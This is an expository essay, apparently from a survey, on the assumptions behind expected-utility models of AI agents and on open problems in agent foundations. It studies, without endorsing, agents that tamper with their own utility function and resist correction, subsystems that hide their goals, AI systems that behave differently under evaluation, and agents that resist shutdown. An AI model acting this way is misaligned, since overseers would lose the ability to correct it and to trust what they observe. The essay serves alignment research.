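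Kosoy wants learning guarantees that cover action as well. The discussion under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* suggests that even if developers never build a Bayesian agent, theorists could use one as a benchmark and prove how close other algorithms come to it. Kosoy's stronger claim concerns regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for its environment. She claims that for any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, the average regret over environments, weighted by some natural prior, must vanish in the limit. She thinks this holds even for deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error, though nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior. If she is right, a theory of agents can drop exact Bayesian updating but has to keep some version of the guarantee.

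### Free information never hurts, on average

An expected-utility maximiser never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in answer to a puzzle of A. J. Ayer's about betting on a horse. Suppose the probability that the horse wins is $p_1$ given that the champion jockey is riding, and $p_2$ given that and much else besides. Both figures are correct relative to their evidence, so Ayer asked why one should bet on the basis of $p_2$. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea behind Good's proof further back. Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Savage included a proof in his 1954 book.

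Suppose an agent can accept or refuse a bet that pays +10 in one of two equally likely states and −10 in the other. Refusing pays 0. With no further information, the bet has an expected value of 0, and so does the whole decision.

Now the agent gets a free signal that is right 80% of the time. Half the time the signal is favourable. The agent then has an 80% chance of winning, so the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and the agent accepts. The other half of the time the signal is unfavourable and the agent refuses, so the decision as a whole is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. With a perfect signal, the agent accepts exactly when it will win, and the decision is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

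For the general proof, let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $A_j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of the observation. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act whatever the result. The informed agent could always ignore the result and pick that same act, so it can't expect to do worse. The two sides are equal when one act is best for every result. For example, if losing the bet cost 50 instead of 10, the agent would refuse the bet even after a favourable 80% signal, so the signal would be worth nothing to it.

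Good's guarantee is about what the agent expects before it looks, so looking can still leave it worse off. In the example, one time in ten the agent gets a favourable signal, accepts and loses 10, when ignoring the signal and refusing would have lost it nothing. The guarantee also doesn't protect the agent from someone who chooses what to show it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, describe a forecaster who starts out 10% confident in some event. One fact would raise this to 40%, and a further fact would lower it to 20%. If the forecaster pays according to how much the information seems to improve the forecast, a seller who knows both facts will earn more by revealing only the first. They point out that people who rate an AI system's answers during training have the same problem.

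*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives the formal conditions for Good's theorem. The states must be independent of the agent's acts, the agent must carry out its plans consistently over time, and its starting probabilities must be well behaved in a technical sense. Independence can fail when other people respond to what the agent knows. Two neighbours might agree to share the cost of a flood that will hit one of their houses, as long as neither knows which. If a free forecast shows which house will flood, the other neighbour will pull out, and both may have been better off without the forecast.

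We can also read Good's theorem as a result about trusting a successor. An agent deciding whether to make an observation is deciding whether to hand its next choice to a slightly different agent with the same goals and better information. Good's theorem shows that it can trust this successor. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar assurance for an agent whose successor is more intelligent as well as better informed. That assurance would be harder to get in a theory where agents sometimes pay to avoid free information.

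### Inferring goals from behaviour

If an agent acts on its beliefs and goals, we might hope to infer them from its behaviour. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning when the goal is a reward function. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda includes a protocol by which an AI system would learn its user's values and act on them, so the agenda needs some version of this inference.

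Even with perfect data on an agent that plans in a known way, we can't recover the reward exactly. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward $r$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ is the agent's discount factor. The two rewards produce the same behaviour. A woman walking to her office may want to get there, or she may enjoy each step closer and dislike each step away by an equal amount. Apart from discounting, any detour cancels out, so her route is the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this family contains every reward that fits the behaviour, and no amount of further data will narrow it down unless we assume something more. One such assumption, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement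 Learning* describes, is that we know some policy that earns an expected reward of zero in every state. This gives us a fixed point from which to measure the rest.

The ambiguity is harmless while the woman's surroundings stay the same, but it can matter when they change, because the extra term depends on where each action used to lead. If the city moves a bridge, the two versions of her reward may predict different routes.

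Inferring preferences gets much harder when we don't know how well the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning. She may like coffee and choose well, hate it and reliably choose the worst option available, or care about nothing and drink it out of habit. Each of these explanations fits everything she does, and so does any other reward function combined with a suitable planner.

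Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the woman who hates coffee and always chooses badly, contrived as she sounds. They measure simplicity by program length. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits the same behaviour, and the instruction to reverse them adds almost nothing to the length. The pairs that seem reasonable to us are also more complicated than some absurd ones, such as "she has a habit of doing exactly what she does", because they have to describe human biases. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible answer is shortest. For ordinary languages, they conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as rational that we can't get from observation alone. People do seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about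 when someone is being irrational.

Such mistakes could be serious. If an AI system has no information about how the person plans, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its regret at least half the maximum possible.

Knowing an agent's goal makes it much easier to infer its beliefs. Levine gives the example of an agent that wants to cure a patient and chooses between two treatments. Suppose we know it thinks that the standard treatment cures half of patients and that the new one works only on patients with a certain gene. We vary the chance that the patient has the gene, and find that the agent switches to the new treatment when the chance reaches 62.5%. At that point it must consider the treatments equally good. Because we know its goal is a cure, we can set the two chances of a cure equal. The agent must therefore believe that the new treatment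 cures 80% of patients with the gene, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Some researchers settle for a partial answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out which actions an AI system might take in new conditions, given all the world models consistent with its behaviour so far. That could be enough to rule out a particular dangerous action. But *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results about recovering goals usually assume the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is collecting data. That assumption may fail if an AI system can tell when it is being evaluated.

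### Reasons to keep the same goal

An agent that can rewrite its own code could give itself a different utility function. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that it would normally choose not to, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self still has that goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an early proof of this for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped that restriction and worked out which kinds of agent the argument applies to.

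They describe a chess-playing system that discovers a bug. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. Suppose the system expects to win 60% of its games if it keeps its current utility function and 10% if it replaces it. If it judges the future by its current utility function, the change lowers its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.1, so it keeps the function and continues to play. If it judged the future by whatever utility function it would have by then, the change would raise its expected utility to 1, so it would make the change. It would then have no reason to try to win at chess, and might act only to prevent anyone from changing it back.

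An agent can also judge outcomes by its current utility function but overlook how modifying itself would change its later choices. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent is indifferent to modifying itself and may wreck its own software by accident. They prove a positive theorem about an agent that uses its current utility function and correctly foresees how its future self will act. If this agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it switches to will also choose optimally by the original utility function in all the situations that actually arise. The theorem assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the environment depend directly on its modifications. It also leaves open whether the agent would tamper with the chess program itself to make it report a win.

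The result depends heavily on perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose choices can each fall short of the best expected utility by up to $\epsilon$. It discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and can earn at most 1 per step. After $t$ steps, its worst-case loss is

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

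With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss can reach the maximum of 10 by step 67, because the agent hardly cares about the distant future and a modification that will ruin everything in 67 steps looks like a tiny mistake today. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 loses no more than 0.2 in the same setting, however long it runs. These are worst cases, and a typical agent could do much better. Still, they show that a proof about ideal agents gives little assurance about slightly imperfect ones.

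Soares and Fallenstein want agents that reliably pursue the goals their developers gave them, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter list this as a problem that several research agendas share. But an agent that protects its goals will also resist developers who try to correct a mistake in those goals. If such an agent is meant to learn what people value by gradually changing its utility function, it has a reason to stop learning. Soares and Fallenstein therefore need an agent that doesn't drift from its goals on its own but lets its programmers change them, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

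An agent may also have its own reasons to change. If others can inspect its goals, it might want to become an agent that always honours contracts, because they would then be more willing to deal with it.

### Combining several utility functions

The last benefit concerns groups. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, considered what happens when each member of a group satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and the group's own preferences do too. He added one condition linking them: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions,

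$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + c$$

with the same weights $w_i$ for every decision. If the group also prefers whatever makes someone better off and nobody worse off, we can take the weights to be positive.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired in various ways. The basic argument starts from the linking condition, under which the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on each member's utility for it. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two, and the same is true of the group. The function from the members' utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it has to be linear.

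To see what the theorem excludes, suppose Ann and Ben are planning a day out. Ann assigns a utility of 1 to the sea, 0 to the hills and 0.4 to the museum. Ben's values for the sea and the hills are reversed, and he also gives the museum 0.4. A group that wanted to protect whoever was worse off would choose the museum over the sea and over the hills, since each of those leaves someone with 0. By independence, it would also have to choose the museum over a coin toss between the sea and the hills. But Ann and Ben both prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. So no group can follow this rule, satisfy the axioms and respect the preferences that all its members share. A weighted sum of their utilities always ranks the sea or the hills above the museum.

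The conclusion is fairly robust to small errors. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the group departs only slightly from its members' unanimous preferences, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

The theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be. If we double all of Ann's utilities, they still describe the same preferences, so the utility functions alone don't determine how much one unit of her utility is worth compared with one unit of Ben's. Harsanyi thought this comparison might have an objective basis if we knew enough about the individuals. There is also a dispute about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism at all. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) discuss the economist Amartya Sen's criticism that it has little relevance to social ethics. A utility function of this kind represents which gambles someone would accept, and it may not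 measure how well her life is going.

The theorem also fails when people disagree about probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Suppose Ann and Ben can have a contest in which the winner gains 10 units of utility and the loser loses 15, and each is 80% confident of winning. Each expects to gain 5, so both want the contest. But the total is −5 whoever wins, so a group that assigns any sensible probability to the result and adds up their utilities with equal weights would reject the contest.

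People who work on alignment use Harsanyi's theorem to argue about what an AI system should do when it serves several people. The theorem says that if the system satisfies the expected-utility axioms and respects unanimous preferences, it must maximise some weighted sum of the people's utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Demski, and Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, as appealing to this result, but argues that other rules may often be better in practice, even for someone who accepts the weighted sum as an ideal. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) deals with AI systems that have different goals and may come into conflict. It draws on game theory, which usually gives each player its own utility function. Ngo wants one theory for minds, people and countries, and for him a fixed weighted sum leaves out the competition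 and bargaining among the parts. He would have to replace Harsanyi's theorem with another account of when a group of agents is itself an agent.

### What each benefit rests on

| Benefit | Main assumptions | Use in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of behaviour | Goals and beliefs are simpler than the behaviour and stay the same across situations | Predicting what a system will do outside its tests |
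| Separate beliefs and goals | An outcome is equally good in whichever state it occurs; for repairs, the system also has separate parts | Correcting a system's goal without damaging its knowledge, or the reverse |
| Limited cost of learning | Some hypothesis in the mixture predicts well, and the agent can compute the mixture | Guarantees for systems that learn, and a benchmark for other algorithms |
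| Free information never lowers expected utility | Looking costs nothing and affects nothing but the agent's beliefs, which it updates by conditionalisation | Systems that check before they act, and that can trust a better-informed successor |
| Inferring goals from behaviour | We know roughly how the agent plans, and it behaves the same when observed | Learning what people value, and finding out what an AI system is pursuing |
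| Reason to preserve the utility function | The agent optimises perfectly, foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal | Keeping an intended goal through self-modification |
| Weighted sum for groups | The members and the group all satisfy the axioms and share the same probabilities | Serving several people at once, and modelling groups as agents |

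## Assumptions that real agents break

AIXI nearly meets the conditions in this table, because it has unlimited computing power and stands outside its world. A person, a robot or a trained AI system has neither advantage. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He interacts with it only through the screen and the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he knows exactly how each would respond to any sequence of presses. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her decisions are facts about it. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but nobody has a comparable model of Emmy.

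Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four overlapping problems. The first three are *decision theory*, *embedded world-models* and *robust delegation*. Decision theory is about what it means for an agent to choose the best action when there is only one world and the agent does only one thing in it. Embedded world-models is about how an agent can represent a world that contains it and is too big to fit in its head. Robust delegation is about how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or become one by learning, and be confident that the successor will still pursue the agent's goals.

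The last problem, *subsystem alignment*, is keeping Emmy's own parts from working against her. If she wants to save the world, she might set up a subsystem whose only job is to make money. It might then suggest plans that seem merely profitable but would wreck the world. She could also create a subsystem that works against her by accident. If she searches a large space of programs for one that does well on a test, the winner may be an optimiser with its own goal and a reason to hide it. An agent whose parts conflict may have no single utility function for it to preserve or for an observer to infer.

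### When none of the hypotheses is true

A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include Emmy, and therefore the model itself. So she has to use hypotheses that are all false in some way, which violates realizability, the assumption that one of them is true.

A coin is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. It starts with equal confidence in each, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are

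$$\frac{P(\text{70\% heads} \mid \text{tosses})}{P(\text{30\% heads} \mid \text{tosses})} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{h-t}$$

When heads is six ahead, the learner is 99.4% sure of the first hypothesis. But with a fair coin the lead is a random walk, so it eventually returns to zero and goes just as far the other way. The learner therefore keeps switching forever between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other. More evidence makes it more confident without making it more accurate. The chance that it is more than 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses is 62% after 100 tosses and 96% after 10,000.

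The bound on the extra loss from learning still holds, but it is of little use here. The learner's total log loss is never more than 1 bit above that of its better hypothesis. But in the long run, both hypotheses lose about an eighth of a bit more per toss than someone who always predicts 50%, and so does the learner.

Free information can also do harm. Suppose someone offers the learner a bet that pays 10 if the next toss is heads and costs 15 if it is tails. Before seeing any tosses, the learner rightly refuses, because the bet is worth −2.5. If it first watches the coin and sees six more heads than tails, it puts the chance of heads at about 70%, values the bet at about +2.4 and accepts, though the bet is still worth −2.5. Good's theorem is right that the learner *expects* to benefit from watching, but that expectation comes from its false hypotheses.

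Without realizability, a learner's estimates of averages and hidden quantities can also be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify what causes what. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI's predictions are nearly as good as any computable predictor's even if the world isn't computable, but all existing proofs that its *actions* are good assume realizability.

If there are several agents, realizability may be impossible as well as unlikely. For example, two people playing rock-paper-scissors to win can't both predict the other's move better than chance. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with access to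 one can give positive probability to each other's true behaviour, but they also need unlimited computing power.

An agent could instead start with a few hypotheses and add more as it thinks of them. Clifton suggested this approach in a 2019 research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, but noted that no known decision theory took into account that an agent's list of hypotheses might change. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which replaces the single probability distribution with a credal set, is a different attempt to avoid assuming realizability.

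### Knowing every consequence

The laws of probability require you to be certain of anything that follows from what you are already certain of, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how demanding this is with the example of someone offering you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple arithmetic, so the laws of probability require you to be certain of it already.

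An agent without logical omniscience is open to sure losses. If you think there is a 30% chance that 82,717 is prime, you should be willing to pay 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it is. Someone who knows that 82,717 is divisible by 181 can sell you that ticket with no risk.

Faster computers would help with this example but not with the general problem. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can assign probabilities that fit all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. An agent could start with inconsistent probabilities and update whenever it proves a theorem. But then none of its hypotheses is correct, and its beliefs can swing back and forth like those of the learner with the coin. Ordinary evidence also becomes harder to use, because the agent may not have worked out what a hypothesis predicts. Under logical induction, a theory that Garrabrant and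 colleagues published in 2016, the agent only has to avoid losses that someone could find with limited computation.

Exact beliefs also require a lot of memory. Fifty yes-or-no propositions can be true or false in about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and without further assumptions an agent needs a probability for each. We needed so few numbers for the ten weather signs in the umbrella example because the signs were independent once we knew whether it would rain. Engineers rely heavily on similar assumptions, but even with them the exact calculation is usually infeasible.

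Real agents are not logically omniscient, which makes it harder to predict what they will do from their goals, or to infer their goals from what they do. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. So before the first move, two ideal Bayesian agents who cared only about winning would agree to a draw, or one would resign. Real players do neither, even when they want to win just as much. And an observer who assumed that a player knew all the consequences of the rules would see her first blunder and conclude that she wanted to lose.

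Harsanyi's theorem may also not apply to real agents, because it requires everyone in the group to have the same probabilities. Two people with the same evidence and starting beliefs can still disagree about whether a number is prime because one of them has spent longer checking.

One possible defence is that an agent can satisfy expected utility theory without calculating anything. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that habits and plans can be ways of maximising expected utility with little computation. Someone who brushes her teeth every morning without thinking may be choosing perfectly well. But this doesn't help an agent in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose that turning left is worth 5 to it, turning right is worth 7, and working out which is better reduces the payoff by 1. Calculating first is worth 6, so according to the theory it should turn right without calculating. But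 an agent that hasn't done the calculation may have no way to know that.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It should take the ten. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will, it assigns probability zero to taking the five. If it then calculates the expected utility of taking the five by conditioning on that action, the formula gives 0/0.

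Another agent might use proofs instead. It has its own source code and its world's, and the world pays out whichever note the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the five, though we might expect no such proof to turn up.

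The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that *if* there is a proof of some sentence $P$, then $P$ is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove $P$ itself. Writing $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable" and $\vdash$ for "the system proves",

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P$$

Now let $P$ be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

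1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent will find a proof, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the five.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In standard logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of $P$ is true too.
4. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. This reasoning uses nothing but the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can carry it out.
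5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The statement "If I take the ten, I get 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. It is false as a claim about what *would* happen, since any agent that took the ten would get 10. This agent never takes the ten, so it will never find that out.

The delivery drone's designers could correct its bad map and leave its goal alone. Here the agent's knowledge of the world is complete and its logic is sound. Its bad conclusion about the ten comes from the rule it uses to choose, so we can't repair its beliefs separately from the rest of the agent.

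Demski and Garrabrant consider several fixes. If the agent looked for short proofs first and acted on the first one it found that one option was better, it would take the ten in this case. But in a less predictable world, the misleading proof may be the shorter one. Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour often fails too. An agent that always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and conclude that turning right is a terrible idea.

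The agent could also occasionally try each action at random. This often works, but the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose an AI system applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a single unpredictable theft, but wouldn't hire a system whose normal policy was to steal.

An agent that others can predict may also do better with less information. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability $p$ that it is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If Alice looks and sees a low card, her best move at that point is to show it and lose nothing. But Bob knows she would do this, so if she keeps a card hidden, he concludes it is high and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is therefore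 50 cents. If Bob knew she hadn't looked, she could keep the card hidden and lose only 25 cents, because he would give a probability of one half. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because looking changes what Bob infers as well as what Alice knows.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has Alice do whatever she would have committed to before seeing the card, so she always keeps it hidden. But her earlier self has to foresee every situation she might end up in, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

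### Do logical counterfactuals exist?

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a related theory for agents that face predictors or copies of themselves. The agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure is running. Suppose all twenty players in Hofstadter's letter game run the same program. Each player reasons that all the replies will be the same and that everyone earns more if they are all C, so each replies C.

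But if the program does output C, then "this program outputs D" is false in the same way that "181 × 457 = 82,718" is false. To reject D, the agent has to work out what would follow if a piece of mathematics were different. A conditional of this type is called a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has a graph showing how changing one logical fact would affect others. They admit that they don't know how to construct it and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. Levinstein and Soares make a similar admission in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek treats this problem as one of the theory's two main challenges. The other is that the theory makes some very counterintuitive recommendations.

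Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, October 2026) went further in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, arguing that the graph cannot exist. She starts with a consistent mathematical theory that can prove the output of any program that produces one. If a program outputs C, adding the supposition that it outputs D produces a contradiction. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that the agent gets a million dollars and that it gets nothing, so someone would have to specify which consequences count. Yudkowsky and Soares at one point call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Taylor thinks it is at least philosophical, and she believes the question has no right answer, so functional decision theory is not well defined. She directs her argument at the specific formula from 2017 and excludes updateless decision theory.

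A defender could reply that other theories have the same problem. An agent that conditions on its own actions gets 0/0 for any action it knows it won't take. A more constructive reply is that agents can plan with a model that leaves them out. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) illustrates this in the short story *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, which doesn't mention Taylor. A robot on a space station guarantees the shortest route, then launches a pizza on one that takes an hour. The customer shows in a simulation that another launch would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that a full simulation of the station would include its own program, and that it wouldn't choose the other route in any accurate simulation. The judge accepts the customer's simulation, which covers only the pizza's flight and is the kind delivery robots normally use for planning.

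That seems a reasonable account of how people manage to take the ten. People think about the money and not about the workings of their own brains. But it doesn't settle the cases that functional decision theory was designed for. In Hofstadter's game, a model that leaves out one player still contains nineteen copies of that player. We have to decide whether those copies change their replies when the player does, and Taylor thinks that question has no answer. The story's narrator also wonders whether robots could ever use the full simulation to plan.

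### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons the way it does. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. The agent can't check all of the successor's future actions, so it needs to show in general that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. For this it must prove, for each action, "if the system proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that sentence only for actions that it can already prove safe. If it could prove the corresponding sentence for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. Levine notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which the statement is a contradiction, so a system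 that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

This is the Löbian obstacle. An agent can avoid it by building a successor with a weaker proof system. If we add axioms to a proof system stating that whatever it proves is true, the resulting stronger system can prove that the original is sound, though not that it is sound itself. An agent using the stronger system can therefore trust a successor that uses the original. But then each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before, and a self-improving agent needs the opposite. Trusting successors for no reason doesn't work either. An agent that has to press a button at some point can put it off every day because it trusts its successor to press it tomorrow, and then no one ever presses it.

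Everitt and colleagues' theorem about preserving goals assumes that the agent correctly foresees what its future self will do, so it does not solve this problem. Demski and Garrabrant compare the trust an agent needs to planning a drive through a new city, where you choose the route in advance but leave the individual steps to your future self. They report that results on tiling, in which an agent approves successors of its own kind, cover only limited types of agent, such as those that accept any option above some threshold.

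Researchers continued to work on the problem in 2025 and 2026. James Payor went through a small case in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), and Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) concerns a lemma of Payor's that resembles Löb's theorem. Let "trust in $P$" mean the sentence "if $P$ is provable, then $P$". Löb's theorem begins with a proof of trust in $P$. Payor's lemma begins with a proof that if trust in $P$ is *provable*, then $P$ is true:

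$$\text{if } \vdash \Box(\Box P \to P) \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

The proof is short. If $P$ is provable, then trust in $P$ is provable, because it follows from $P$. By the starting assumption, $P$ is then true. This proves trust in $P$, and applying the assumption again proves $P$. The lemma suits cases where agents can make $P$ true by acting on their trust, as when several agents will cooperate once each can prove that the others can be relied on. It doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, since a system that proves trust in every statement still proves everything.

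Ashe Vazquez Nuñez described a different danger in *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (2026). In a simple hypothetical case, an agent expects its future self to abandon any long project, so it never starts one and never gets evidence that it would have finished.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) is about the limits on what an agent can verify about a proposed modification to itself. It relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets us write programs that use their own descriptions. For example, suppose a checker is meant to approve a modification exactly when it is an improvement. We can write a modification that runs the checker on its own description, then behaves badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it. The checker is wrong either way, unless it never answers. An agent could still verify many ordinary modifications, or refuse any that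 it can't verify and so miss some real improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* also shows that an agent's true performance can fall even if its goals never change, because the proxy used to measure the real objective differs from it.

### Bounded optimality

In the 1990s Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a way to define rationality for an agent with limited computing power. Instead of asking which action is best, they asked which program is best for a particular machine. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that can run on machine $M$, and $V(\ell, M, E)$ is the expected utility of running program $\ell$ on it in the environments $E$, then the bounded-optimal program is

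$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E)$$

Suppose a computer has ten seconds for each move in a chess game. A program will lose if it tries to search every continuation, because it runs out of time, or if it plays the first legal move it finds. The bounded-optimal program is the one that wins most often within the time limit, and it may well make mistakes that a slower program would avoid. Bounded optimality solves the problem of whether to calculate before turning left or right, because the time a program spends computing already counts against it, and a program can be optimal without being logically omniscient.

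The definition also gives the right answer to the five-and-ten problem, since a program that takes the ten scores higher than one that takes the five. But someone outside the world, in Alexei's position, has to compare the programs. Emmy would still need to find the program and have a reason to trust it. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar objection to a 2012 proposal by Orseau and Ring, which measures an agent's intelligence from the point of view of an extremely intelligent designer who chooses an agent to put into the world.

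The designer also needs probabilities for the environments in $E$. If the true environment isn't among them, the best program by the designer's standards may do badly in practice, so the designer now faces the realizability problem instead of the agent. The definition also doesn't specify the program's internal structure. The best program for a small machine could be a table of reflexes, with no separate beliefs and goals to find or correct.

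## Whether capable agents must behave like expected-utility maximisers

A small machine may do best with reflexes, but perhaps every highly capable agent ends up maximising expected utility. If so, a wider theory would matter mainly for weaker agents and for understanding how strong ones develop. The usual reason for expecting capable agents to maximise expected utility is the coherence argument: an agent that breaks an axiom of expected utility theory can be led into a loss it could have avoided.

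### The coherence argument

Alignment researchers often cite the version in Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If we can't describe an agent as maximising expected utility, it will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. This means that another available strategy would have been better in some way the agent cares about, and worse in none.
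2. A sufficiently capable agent won't follow dominated strategies, or at least none that we could spot.
3. So we will be able to describe a sufficiently capable agent as maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so the second premise refers only to mistakes we could spot. A machine much more intelligent than we are will still look coherent to us, because we won't be able to see its remaining mistakes. Many writers further conclude that such an agent will gather resources and resist being shut down.

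Yudkowsky supports the first premise with examples. In one, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will always pay five cents to swap a slice for one they prefer. They start with a slice of mushroom and three dollars.

| Trade | Slice they now hold | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | mushroom | $3.00 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | pineapple | $2.95 |
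| Pineapple for onion | onion | $2.90 |
| Onion for mushroom | mushroom | $2.85 |

They have the slice they started with and 15 cents less. After twenty rounds they have no money. This is a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, since onion would need a higher utility than pineapple, pineapple a higher utility than mushroom, and mushroom a higher utility than onion.

We can turn the example into a small theorem. Let $m(x,y)$ be the amount an agent would pay to switch from $x$ to $y$, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose no round trip costs the agent money overall. Then if $m(x,y)$ and $m(y,z)$ are positive, $m(z,x)$ must be negative, meaning the agent would demand payment to go from $z$ back to $x$. Otherwise, the round trip would be a money pump.

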